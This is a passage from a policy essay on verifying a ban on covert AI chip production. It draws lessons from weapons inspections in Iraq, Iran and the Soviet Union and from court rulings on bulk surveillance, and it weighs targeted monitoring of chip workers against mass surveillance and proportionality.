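Before the 2003 Iraq war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad. Hans Blix, who led the UN team, reported in March 2003 that only 10 of the 38 people approached had accepted a private interview on his terms. After the invasion, American investigators confirmed that interviewees who denied Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme were telling the truth. Western governments had also believed an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. An agency that rewards people for reporting a covert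 chip programme would hear false stories too, and would need access to suspected sites to check them.

### Iran's undeclared sites

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. IAEA officials then asked about press and other public reports of enrichment work at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. The IAEA (2003) reported that Iran admitted making parts there for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes, but denied using nuclear material. The site had passed as a watch factory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*.

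Iran altered its Kalaye workshop before it let inspectors take samples there. Inspectors swabbed surfaces in August 2003, and laboratories still found particles of both low and highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA told Iran that September. Iran then acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye and had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12, PBS (2003) reported.

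Inspectors did not find Iran's next secret enrichment plant either, which was being built inside a mountain at Fordow. American, British and French intelligence agencies had been watching the site, and the three countries' leaders announced its existence in September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, probably because it knew the plant had been discovered. In 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took 55,000 pages and 183 discs of nuclear files, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think-tank that opposed the nuclear deal with Iran. Baker describes how the IAEA later followed up tips from governments by taking samples at three suspected sites, and found processed uranium at all of them.

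Inspectors who know that a site exists still need access to it. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency says it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) describes Western governments accusing Tehran of "stonewalling". Iran's nuclear facilities have also been attacked again in a war that began in February (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). If a state bombed a suspected fab, the host might likewise close all its other sites to inspectors.

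The inspections concerned workshops, imports and officials, not ordinary Iranians. But nuclear scientists could be killed if they were identified. Assassins killed several between 2010 and 2020, and Israel killed at least ten more in June 2025. Iran has accused the IAEA of exposing scientists' identities, but nobody has independently confirmed this. A register of chip specialists would also need strong protection, because exposing their identities could put them in similar danger.

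### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 convention that bans biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after joining. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and its military counterparts employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some distinguished American scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but had little detail until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, and their hosts tried to mislead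 them about what the equipment was for. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

Despite its size, the programme ran for almost 17 years before a senior insider described it to the West. This is probably the closest parallel to a covert production line inside a legal chip factory, because the programme's buildings and skills also had innocent uses, and a visitor who saw a fermenter could not tell what it was for.

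### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor of URENCO, a European uranium enrichment company. He copied centrifuge designs and supplier lists. Dutch officials became suspicious and had him moved to less sensitive work, but he returned to Pakistan in late 1975 and led its enrichment programme. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later claimed that the CIA had asked the Dutch authorities to leave Khan alone so that it could follow him.

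From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The centrifuges that Iran tested at Kalaye followed a Pakistani design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*. Khan used middlemen in Dubai, engineers in several countries and a Malaysian factory that made parts. The factory's owners said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. American and British agencies eventually recruited an informant inside the network. In October 2003 they had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

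The investigation took well over a decade, even though it centred on a few dozen traders and engineers and the companies they used. The Dutch had identified the right man in 1975, so a lack of surveillance does not explain their failure. Export controls had not done much better in Iraq, where Davis and Kay found restricted steel and specialised machine tools from several Western countries. Identifying the manufacturer did not reveal who had sold the goods to Iraq, because they could pass through intermediaries.

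### Access to undeclared sites

Negotiators of the original nuclear inspection agreements had mostly expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants. After Iraq, IAEA members agreed to a stronger model, the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it must report more of its nuclear industry, including centrifuge factories that hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go elsewhere in the country, but there they must first take environmental samples and can look around only if the samples do not settle the question. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way.

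The IAEA believes that if inspectors had had such powers in 1991, they would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. This is plausible because inspectors already visited Tuwaitha. It is less clear that they would have prevented the work at Tarmiya, a separate site where Iraq had begun industrial enrichment, because they would first have needed a reason to go there. According to Baker, tips from intelligence agencies seem irreplaceable for finding undeclared sites.

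He knows of no state that has built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol applied to it. That is encouraging, but few states are likely to have tried. The protocol is also voluntary, and the agency can take years to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had the protocol in force.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives inspectors more direct access. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. The host may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team arrives, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let inspectors past the perimeter. Four and a half days would probably still be too short to dismantle a lithography line and erase the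 signs of it.

Once the team is inside, the host can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computer screens, limit which samples the team takes, or let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it has withheld is not a violation.

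Managed access would suit a search for undeclared chipmaking machines. A fab could hide the settings on its screens and still let inspectors count the machines and follow the pipes. Trade secrets would be much harder to hide if inspectors had to examine the masks or a finished chip. The host could ask a laboratory to examine them instead and report only whether the design was permitted, but both sides would have to trust that laboratory.

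No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect. Accusing another state is politically risky, especially if the inspectors then find nothing, and the accused state may retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. A chip agreement that depended on challenge inspections could have the same problem. If the inspecting body had a small annual quota of visits and used it routinely, each visit would be less of an accusation.

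### Three inspections or seven

Inspection quotas can cause disputes. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that foreign inspectors might visit some of the sites where tremors had occurred. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept.

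A simple model shows what the four extra visits would have bought. Suppose that seismologists could not identify 70 tremors in a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. If n is the number of inspections, the chance of visiting at least one test is:

P = 1 − C(65, n)/C(70, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Three inspections give a 20 percent chance of catching the violator, and seven give 42 percent. Good intelligence about where to inspect would raise both figures and could easily matter more than the number of inspections.

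For Moscow, each extra visit also meant foreigners travelling through a closed country with instruments. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never settled their differences. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions from a distance. Underground testing, where a ban would have required inspections, remained legal.

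The War on the Rocks article argues that AI makes this trade-off worse, because better analysis lets inspectors learn more from harmless-looking records. Its example is the monitoring of training runs, but the same problem applies to fabs. A competitor with shipment figures and the readings from a lithography machine's exposure counter would learn how many of a fab's chips fail. The article recommends that inspected parties be able to verify what monitors collect, keep and pass on, though it concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

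### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost their incomes, and Western governments feared they would sell their skills. In 1992 several governments agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay them for civilian research. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* reports that the centre had supported about 74,000 participants since 1994 and spent more than $860 million on some 2,760 projects, or under $12,000 a person in total. The ISTC's *Fact Sheet* now gives more than $1.6 billion and 4,500 projects.

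Early reviews were favourable. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the centre had a positive effect on international security. But the grants often covered only part of a scientist's time, and most recipients kept their jobs at weapons institutes. Congressional auditors, cited by the National Academies, warned that recipients might therefore be continuing their weapons research.

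The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme, which it claimed had supported more than 16,770 people by 2007. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), by the congressional auditor GAO, examined payments on 97 of the programme's projects. Of the 6,453 people paid, 54 percent claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 15 percent were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Some institutes said the money helped them recruit young scientists. The department had no reliable way to check recipients' backgrounds, partly because the Russian government refused to hand over résumés.

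The department also claimed to have helped create 2,790 long-term jobs but had not verified them. It credited one Russian institute with 350 jobs, but the institute told the auditors that it had employed 160 people, mostly part-time. The department had no plan for ending the programme, although a senior Russian official thought it was no longer needed. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) found that a related effort to bring businesses to Russia's closed nuclear cities struggled because the cities were remote and outsiders could not enter freely.

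Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, a survey of Russian scientists, offers the best evidence that the payments did some good. An earlier version of the paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that about 20 percent of the 602 respondents would have considered working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were significantly less willing, while Russian grants made no difference. The survey measured what scientists said they would consider, and those who won Western grants may already have differed from the rest. Ball also worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that ran projects for the Department of Energy.

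Far fewer scientists seem to have sold their skills than the survey might suggest, though nobody can be sure. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, writes that few had done so, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. One former institute director recalled offering his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 because he was desperate for work.

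A similar program for chip engineers would have some advantages. Civilian employers want their skills, so fewer of them would need support, and companies' employment records would show who had worked on which process. But the engineers' home governments would still have to share those records, and Russia would not share such records even while its scientists were receiving American money.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

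The largest difference between inspecting for nuclear material and inspecting for chips is that nuclear material leaves distinctive physical traces. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and enrichment leaves particles that a laboratory can identify from a cloth wipe, as happened with samples from Iran's Kalaye site. The IAEA can also set its detection goal in kilograms. For the most sensitive material, it aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of enough for one weapon, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Chips emit nothing comparable. A wipe from a fab might show residue from process chemicals, but many legal factories use the same ones. The number of chips that would make a violation dangerous is also not fixed, because better algorithms keep lowering it.

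Chip production is easier to monitor in other respects. According to Davis and Kay, a thousand centrifuges can make enough material for several bombs a year and are small enough to conceal fairly easily. Iraq also machined its own magnets. Inspectors of chip production could start with a short list of suppliers, which inspectors in Iraq did not have.

That advantage would shrink if monitors watched only the best equipment. Experts missed Iraq's programme because they had dismissed its method as obsolete, and they underestimated how much modern electronics could improve it. Monitors who concentrated on EUV machines could make the same mistake with immersion machines.

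Chip skills are also far more common than weapons skills. A physicist who has designed a bomb has nearly always worked for a government weapons programme, whereas chip engineers routinely move between legitimate employers. Weapons investigators could treat membership of the programme as evidence in itself, but chip investigators would have to find out what each engineer was working on. They would do better to start from a suspicious site or purchase and then identify the staff.

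In the public accounts, investigators generally found the known weapons programmes through defectors, purchases, images of buildings and captured files. In none of these accounts did they find a programme by monitoring the general population. The accounts are incomplete, however, because intelligence agencies supplied many of the leads and rarely explain how they got them. Some leads may have come from intercepting communications on a large scale.

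Slow detection is a more serious worry. Iraq kept its main programme secret for about ten years and Iran for 18, although both were under weaker inspection rules than the Additional Protocol's. If a covert fab took a decade to build and stayed hidden for as long, inspectors would find it only after it had begun to make chips. A chip agreement would need something like the Additional Protocol's access to undeclared sites from the first day. The nuclear system gained that access only after Iraq had come close to a bomb.

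## Where targeted monitoring ends and mass surveillance begins

Krueger expects that governments could monitor former chip workers without mass surveillance. Whether they could depends on how the two are distinguished. Targeted monitoring covers people or sites that the authorities have chosen for a stated reason tied to the prohibited activity. Mass surveillance collects information on a population at large, most of whom have no link to that activity. Under these definitions, an inspector's visit to a fab is clearly targeted monitoring, and a state that reads everyone's messages is clearly conducting mass surveillance. A register of all former fab workers is harder to classify, because the authorities would have a reason for choosing them, but almost none of them would be making prohibited chips.

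### Five tests

The number of people covered is the most obvious test of mass surveillance, but it can mislead on its own. Ní Loideáin (2021), in *Bulk Surveillance*, describes bulk interception as monitoring the private communications of vast numbers of people, perhaps millions. Governments also keep registers of tens of millions of drivers, yet few people object, because a licence reveals little about how its holder lives.

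The reason for monitoring people matters at least as much as the number monitored. Investigators may monitor someone because they suspect that person, because they are monitoring everyone in the same occupation, or because the person's record is in a database they search. A state that tapped the phones of 300 opposition politicians would monitor few people, but for a reason unrelated to chips.

The information the authorities collect can range from an employer's name to the content of private messages, and they can keep it for anywhere from days to decades. The last test is whether the law confines its use to the search for covert chip production or lets police, tax and immigration officers use it too.

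A measure can do well on one test and badly on another. A metal detector at an airport checks every passenger, whether or not they are suspected of anything, but records nothing about them. A wiretap on a suspected engineer has one target and a good reason, but it also records the engineer's children and doctor.

Whether monitoring is targeted or mass depends mostly on how many people it covers and why it covers them. The harm it does depends mostly on what information is collected, how long it is kept and what else it is used for, although these factors can also affect whether the monitoring is targeted or mass. For example, if police may search a register of chip engineers for any purpose, the engineers are no longer on it only for the reason the authorities gave.

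### *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed several British and American surveillance programmes. Journalists and human-rights groups then challenged Britain's bulk interception of international communications, which led to the European Court of Human Rights' 2021 judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*.

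The British warrants did not name anyone. Intelligence agencies chose the cables most likely to carry foreign communications of interest, and the court concluded that they had apparently intercepted everything on those cables while a warrant was in force. Computers then applied search terms called selectors, such as email addresses. Analysts could open only the messages that this process had added to an index.

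As The Data Brief's *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021) explains, the judges divided the process into four stages: interception and initial retention, filtering, examination, and continued retention and use. They held that the right to privacy applies throughout and that the intrusion grows at each stage, rejecting the government's argument that the only meaningful intrusion came when someone selected a message for examination. By the same reasoning, an agency that copied every customer's electricity records could not claim to have monitored only the customers it flagged.

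The court accepted that the threats states face can justify bulk interception, provided that safeguards apply from start to finish. 11KBW (2021), the chambers of a barrister who represented the British government, notes that states have wide discretion over whether to run a bulk system but less over its safeguards.

Britain's safeguards had three defects, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021). A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, authorised the warrants. The warrant applications did not list the categories of selectors, and nobody had to approve selectors tied to an individual before they were used. All 17 judges found that the system violated the right to privacy. They also found that it violated freedom of expression, because it did too little to protect journalists' confidential material. The ruling concerned a law from 2000 that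 Parliament had already replaced.

The judges voted 12 to 5 to accept Britain's rules on requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies. States in a chip agreement might well exchange such material, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows them to use signals intelligence.

The judges also wrote that a state may authorise bulk interception on fairly wide grounds if the system as a whole has enough guarantees to compensate. Strict rules on use can therefore partly make up for broad collection. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises this approach for treating the safeguards as good practice within an overall assessment instead of as firm requirements. Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the court, discusses how the ruling contributes to separate standards for domestic and foreign surveillance. That could matter for monitoring chip production,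 because each state would mainly want to watch engineers in other countries, who might get the weaker protection.

### The EU Court's data-retention rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union, a separate court in Luxembourg, has been stricter. Its main rulings concern data retention laws, which require phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, in case the authorities want them later.

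In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecom companies to keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people without even an indirect link to serious crime. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court held that member states could not use national law to impose general retention for fighting crime. They could order targeted retention if objective evidence linked the people or places concerned to serious crime, at least indirectly.

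*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed an exception for national security. A state that faces a serious threat, present or foreseeable, may order general retention for a limited period, subject to review by a court or independent body. In *Privacy International*, decided the same day, the judges held that a state may not make companies hand everyone's records to its intelligence agencies.

Later cases applied several of the five tests separately. *SpaceNet* (2022) concerned a German law that would have required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other traffic data for ten. The judges held that these short periods did not make general retention lawful. In an Irish murder case the same year, they ruled that police may not investigate serious crime with records that companies have kept for national security. But in 2024 they let France require internet companies to keep everyone's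 IP addresses to pursue online copyright infringement, provided that the companies store them in a way that reveals nothing precise about anyone's private life.

The two courts therefore differ on how far strength on one test can make up for weakness on another. The human-rights court weighs the system as a whole. The EU Court does not accept quick deletion by companies as an excuse for the general collection of revealing data, though it is more lenient if the data reveals little.

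Both courts have authority in the Netherlands and Germany, where ASML and Zeiss have their headquarters, but not in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or China. Their rulings also concern communications, so applying them to employment or electricity-use records is an inference.

### The American phone-records programme

For over a decade, the United States collected telephone records nationwide but narrowly restricted searches of them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect the records in bulk without a court order. In May 2006 the government brought the programme under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The court renewed its orders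 about every 90 days for seven years, but none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was lawful until after Snowden had exposed it.

Under these orders, certain phone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records showed the numbers involved and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The agency kept them for five years.

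Analysts could search the records only by starting from a "seed", usually a phone number, for which one of 22 officials had found reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. They used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. The programme was targeted in its choice of seeds, but it collected records of most Americans' calls.

Each search also let analysts see the calls of everyone in contact with the seed, of those people's contacts, and of the contacts' own contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the official review, calculated that if each person had 75 new contacts, one search would return the records of more than 420,000 numbers. Three hundred searches would return more than 120 million, if none of the results overlapped.

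From 2012 the NSA could run these searches automatically and put the results in a separate database called the corporate store. Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting anyone of terrorism. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches, and the five-year limit no longer applied. ACLU of Texas' *NSA's Shadow Database* calls this a back door to much of the same phone data.

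The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent bipartisan agency, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them, and if the whole nation's calls were "relevant", the word would set no limit. The law also gave no basis for ordering companies to hand over new records each day, and it allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. The board also found that the programme broke a law that restricts what phone companies may disclose about their customers. Two of the five members disagreed that the programme was illegal.

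The board also found little benefit. Even with access to classified documents, it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Most of the programme's other leads duplicated the FBI's own work.

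The board saw no evidence of bad faith by officials, but it expected the programme to discourage confidential contact between journalists and their sources, and between campaign groups and whistleblowers. A similar programme aimed at covert fabs could deter the informants that inspectors would need.

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Under the replacement program, phone companies kept the records and handed over those within two steps of an approved target. In 2018 the NSA had only 11 targets, but it received 434 million records involving about 19 million phone numbers and other identifiers. It shut the program down in 2019, after technical faults had given it records it had no right to receive.

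### Four hard cases

A register of former fab workers would cover tens or hundreds of thousands of people because of their occupation. States already register doctors and people who handle explosives, and hardly anyone calls that mass surveillance. But doctors know about the register before they choose the job, and many chip workers left the industry before anyone proposed a halt. The EU Court's test for targeted retention would also be awkward to apply, because having worked at a fab shows that someone could help a violator, not that they are likely to.

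Such a register would still be targeted if it listed only people in relevant jobs, recorded little more than their employer and address, and removed them once their skills were out of date. It would be much harder to defend if it included everyone at the chip companies, because the stated reason for it would not apply to staff who had never worked on chipmaking.

The answer would change again if a register included location data. A register that followed the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version of Article IX and continuously tracked people's "whereabouts" would record where they worship and whom they visit. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain even a week of one suspect's past phone locations.

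Searching electricity records for hidden fabs could be targeted monitoring or mass surveillance, depending on where the search starts. If inspectors asked only for the records of customers with steady loads above 5 megawatts, about as much as 4,000 American homes use, they would receive information mostly about businesses. They would still have many innocent sites to rule out. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of them very large.

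Lowering the threshold soon makes the search indiscriminate. The same paper notes that a load of 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, is typical of mid-size commercial customers, who number in the millions. Chip inspectors would have no reason to set the threshold that low, because no fab could run on so little power. Inspectors looking for small data centres would be tempted to do so, and might then share the results.

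For more than a decade, Sacramento's publicly owned electricity company ran something close to a search of every customer. It checked home customers' meter data across whole postcode areas for heavy use that might indicate cannabis growing, and gave the police more than 33,000 tips. A California court ruled in 2025 that the practice broke the state's privacy law.

The purpose of collecting data can matter as much as the data itself. In 2018 an American appeals court ruled on a city's practice of recording household electricity use every 15 minutes, which can reveal when people are at home. The judges held that this was a search but a reasonable one, partly because the city was not using the readings to look for crimes.

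Two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include financial intelligence. Inspectors could start with the sellers and ask who had paid ASML, Zeiss or a maker of EUV photoresist. That would produce a fairly short list of buyers, nearly all of them companies. Violators would probably buy through shell companies, so inspectors would then have to trace the money behind suspicious buyers, but they would have a reason for each step.

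Banks could be required to search all their accounts for payments to a list of suppliers and report only the matches. They already screen payments against sanctions lists, so this would require little new collection, and the inspecting body would never see most people's accounts. The search might still count as an intrusion on everyone. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU Court treated automated analysis of all users' communications data as a serious interference with their rights, even though the companies ran it and the state initially learned nobody's name. Searching all accounts for unusual spending would be worse, because it would examine medical bills and political donations without looking for a particular purchase.

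Contacts are the hardest of the four to contain. Suppose that a monitored engineer has k contacts, that each of them has k more, and so on. After h steps, the number of people newly reached is at most:

N = kʰ

If each person has 100 contacts, the first step reaches 100 people, the second 10,000 and the third a million. The real numbers would be lower because engineers share many friends and colleagues. If half of each person's contacts had already been reached, the second step would add 5,000 people and the third 250,000.

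With each step away from a suspect, the number of people included grows and the reason for including them weakens. Someone who regularly calls an engineer suspected of working at a covert fab may know something about it. A person three steps away has never spoken to the engineer, and may be included only because they share a dentist with one of the engineer's contacts. Even one step would be broad if it started from everyone on a register of specialists. Five thousand specialists with 100 contacts each could bring in half a million other people, most of them relatives and friends outside the industry. Checking contacts is therefore targeted only if it starts from someone under individual suspicion, and in most cases only for the first step.

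### False alarms

A wide search also produces more false alarms. Suppose that 200 people work on a covert chip project, and that a monitoring system flags 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real system. If c is the number of people in the project, N the number monitored, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

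S = dc / (dc + f(N − c))

The system flags 180 members of the project however many other people it monitors, as long as all 200 are among them. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the size of the group:

| People monitored | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 180 | 48 | 79% |
| 200,000 | 180 | 1,998 | 8% |
| 100 million | 180 | about 1 million | 0.02% |

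If each flag took an investigator one day to check, checking the flags among 200,000 workers would take about ten person-years, and checking those among 100 million people would take about 4,500. For 8 percent of flags to be correct in the larger group, as in the smaller one, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate to one in 50,000.

High error rates also occur in practice. In a 2022 ruling on air passenger records, the EU Court noted that at least five out of six people whom automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The court requires a person to review each match before the authorities act against the passenger.

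A second check helps much more in the smaller group. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. It would leave 162 correct flags and about 20 false ones among the 200,000 workers, so 89 percent would be correct. Among 100 million people, it would leave the same 162 correct flags but about 10,000 false ones. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because an engineer on a long sabbatical abroad might look suspicious in both employment and travel records.

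Investigators could also look for geographic clusters, since the members of a covert project need a place to work. It would be striking if 180 of about 2,200 flagged chip workers lived near the same small town. In a search of the whole population, any town of 18,000 people would produce about 180 false alarms, so the cluster would be much harder to notice.

This assumes that the violators are in the monitored group. If only half of the project's staff were on the register of 200,000, the system would flag 90 of them and about 4 percent of its flags would be correct. That might still be enough, because inspectors need to find only one person who leads them to the fab. But a state could staff the project with graduates it had trained since the halt, who would not be on a register of former workers. A search of the whole population would include these graduates, but their names would be among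 a million others.

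## Whether the monitoring would be proportionate

Monitoring can have a clear target and still be excessive. A government that followed 5,000 lithography specialists day and night would be watching a defined group for a stated reason, but it would also be intruding heavily on people who had done nothing wrong. Courts test for this by asking whether a measure is proportionate. Scher and colleagues call the measures in their draft "proportionate to the risks", but they weigh the agreement as a whole against the overall danger, whereas a court would examine each measure separately.

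### The test and the rights at stake

The proportionality test in human-rights law has four parts. A measure must have a legitimate aim, such as public safety. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would do nearly as well. Finally, it must strike a fair balance between the harm it does to people's rights and the good it does. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court explained that the importance of the aim counts in this last step only to the extent that the measure will contribute to achieving it, so the severity of a danger adds little to the case for a measure that would barely reduce it.

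Monitoring chip production could affect at least four rights. Collecting an engineer's work history or location intrudes on privacy. A register limits people's freedom to choose an occupation if employers avoid hiring those listed on it. Travel notices restrict freedom of movement. Former colleagues might stop meeting if contact between them looked suspicious, which would restrict their freedom of association.

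The main UN treaty on civil and political rights protects privacy, movement and association, while another on economic and social rights protects freely chosen work. The United States has ratified only the first treaty and China only the second, so a chip agreement between them would need its own commitment to all four rights.

Preventing the secret production of dangerous technology is a legitimate aim, and most courts would defer to a government's view of the danger. A register that also kept engineers from joining foreign rivals, as Taiwan's and South Korea's rules do, would need a separate justification for that second aim. No court has ruled on monitoring a chip halt, so any prediction of how courts would treat particular measures rests on analogy.

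### Supplier audits and fab inspections

Supplier audits would probably pass the proportionality test easily. They cover the sales records of companies, which have weaker claims to privacy than individuals and already keep many of these records for export controls. Audits are also suitable, because a covert fab needs machines and parts that few firms sell. Letting suppliers certify their own sales would be less intrusive, but much less effective if a supplier's government wanted to hide a sale. The necessity test would still limit how much auditors could ask for. Examining everyone who buys nitrogen or silane would be hard to justify when auditors could learn nearly as much from records of more specialised purchases.

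Fab inspections are more intrusive because they expose trade secrets and put staff under observation. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to privacy can extend to business premises, but suggested that states may have more freedom to intervene there than in homes. Governments also already inspect some private firms permanently. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors on site.

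Cameras and exposure counters, combined with occasional visits, would be less intrusive than resident inspectors and might work nearly as well at a fab that made only older chips. Resident inspectors would be easier to justify at a fab that could switch to a prohibited design within months.

Challenge inspections affect more people. Under Article X of the draft, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the request. In the meantime, officials from another state could search people and vehicles leaving it. Searching lorries makes sense if inspectors suspect that someone is removing a lithography machine, but they would need to search a cleaner's bag only if they suspected that someone was removing chips. The machines in a fab are too large to fit in a home, so inspectors would have no reason to look for one there.

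The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but the executive council must approve each one by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The veto protects their secrets but makes inspections much less useful against the two states most able to cheat. Other countries would have to accept the intrusion without getting the same assurance about the United States and China.

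### Employer reports, locations and data searches

Reporting their employer once a year would take specialists little time. If 50,000 people spent 15 minutes each on the form, the total would be 12,500 hours, or about seven person-years. A more serious concern is that Article X requires the agreement's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and both would use it in verification efforts built on their intelligence services. A Taiwanese engineer might reasonably object to the Chinese government being told each year where she works.

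A less intrusive design is possible in countries where the tax office already has records of who employs whom. That office could check a list of specialists against its records and tell inspectors only about unexplained gaps or apparently nonexistent employers. This would work nearly as well against a private firm or a foreign recruiter, but neither method would do much against a government running its own covert fab. Reporting is therefore easiest to justify when it covers people in relevant jobs, limits what information leaves the country, and is meant as a defence against recruiters more than against states.

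Routinely tracking specialists' whereabouts would probably fail the necessity test, since address records and occasional visits could provide much of the same information. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted about three months of satellite tracking of a bombing suspect's movements, partly because investigators had first tried less intrusive methods. That reasoning could support tracking an engineer whom other evidence linked to a covert fab, but not tracking thousands of people for decades only because of their skills.

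Travel notices are a harder case. In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the same court ruled against a foreign travel ban on a retired officer who knew military secrets, partly because he could have passed them on without leaving the country. Engineers usually have to be at a fab to use their tacit knowledge, so restricting travel is more suitable for chip skills than for written secrets. But asking for notice of long stays abroad would be milder than a ban and nearly as effective, because getting a fab working takes much longer than a two-week holiday.

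Population-wide data searches would interfere with more people's rights than any other form of monitoring and would contribute the least to finding covert chip production. To justify searching everyone's bank or phone records, inspectors would have to show that starting from suppliers, industrial power users and known specialists had failed, and that the wider search would not produce more false alarms than they could investigate.

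### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

Some people would reply that ordinary standards do not apply when everyone's life is at stake. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument of this kind. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

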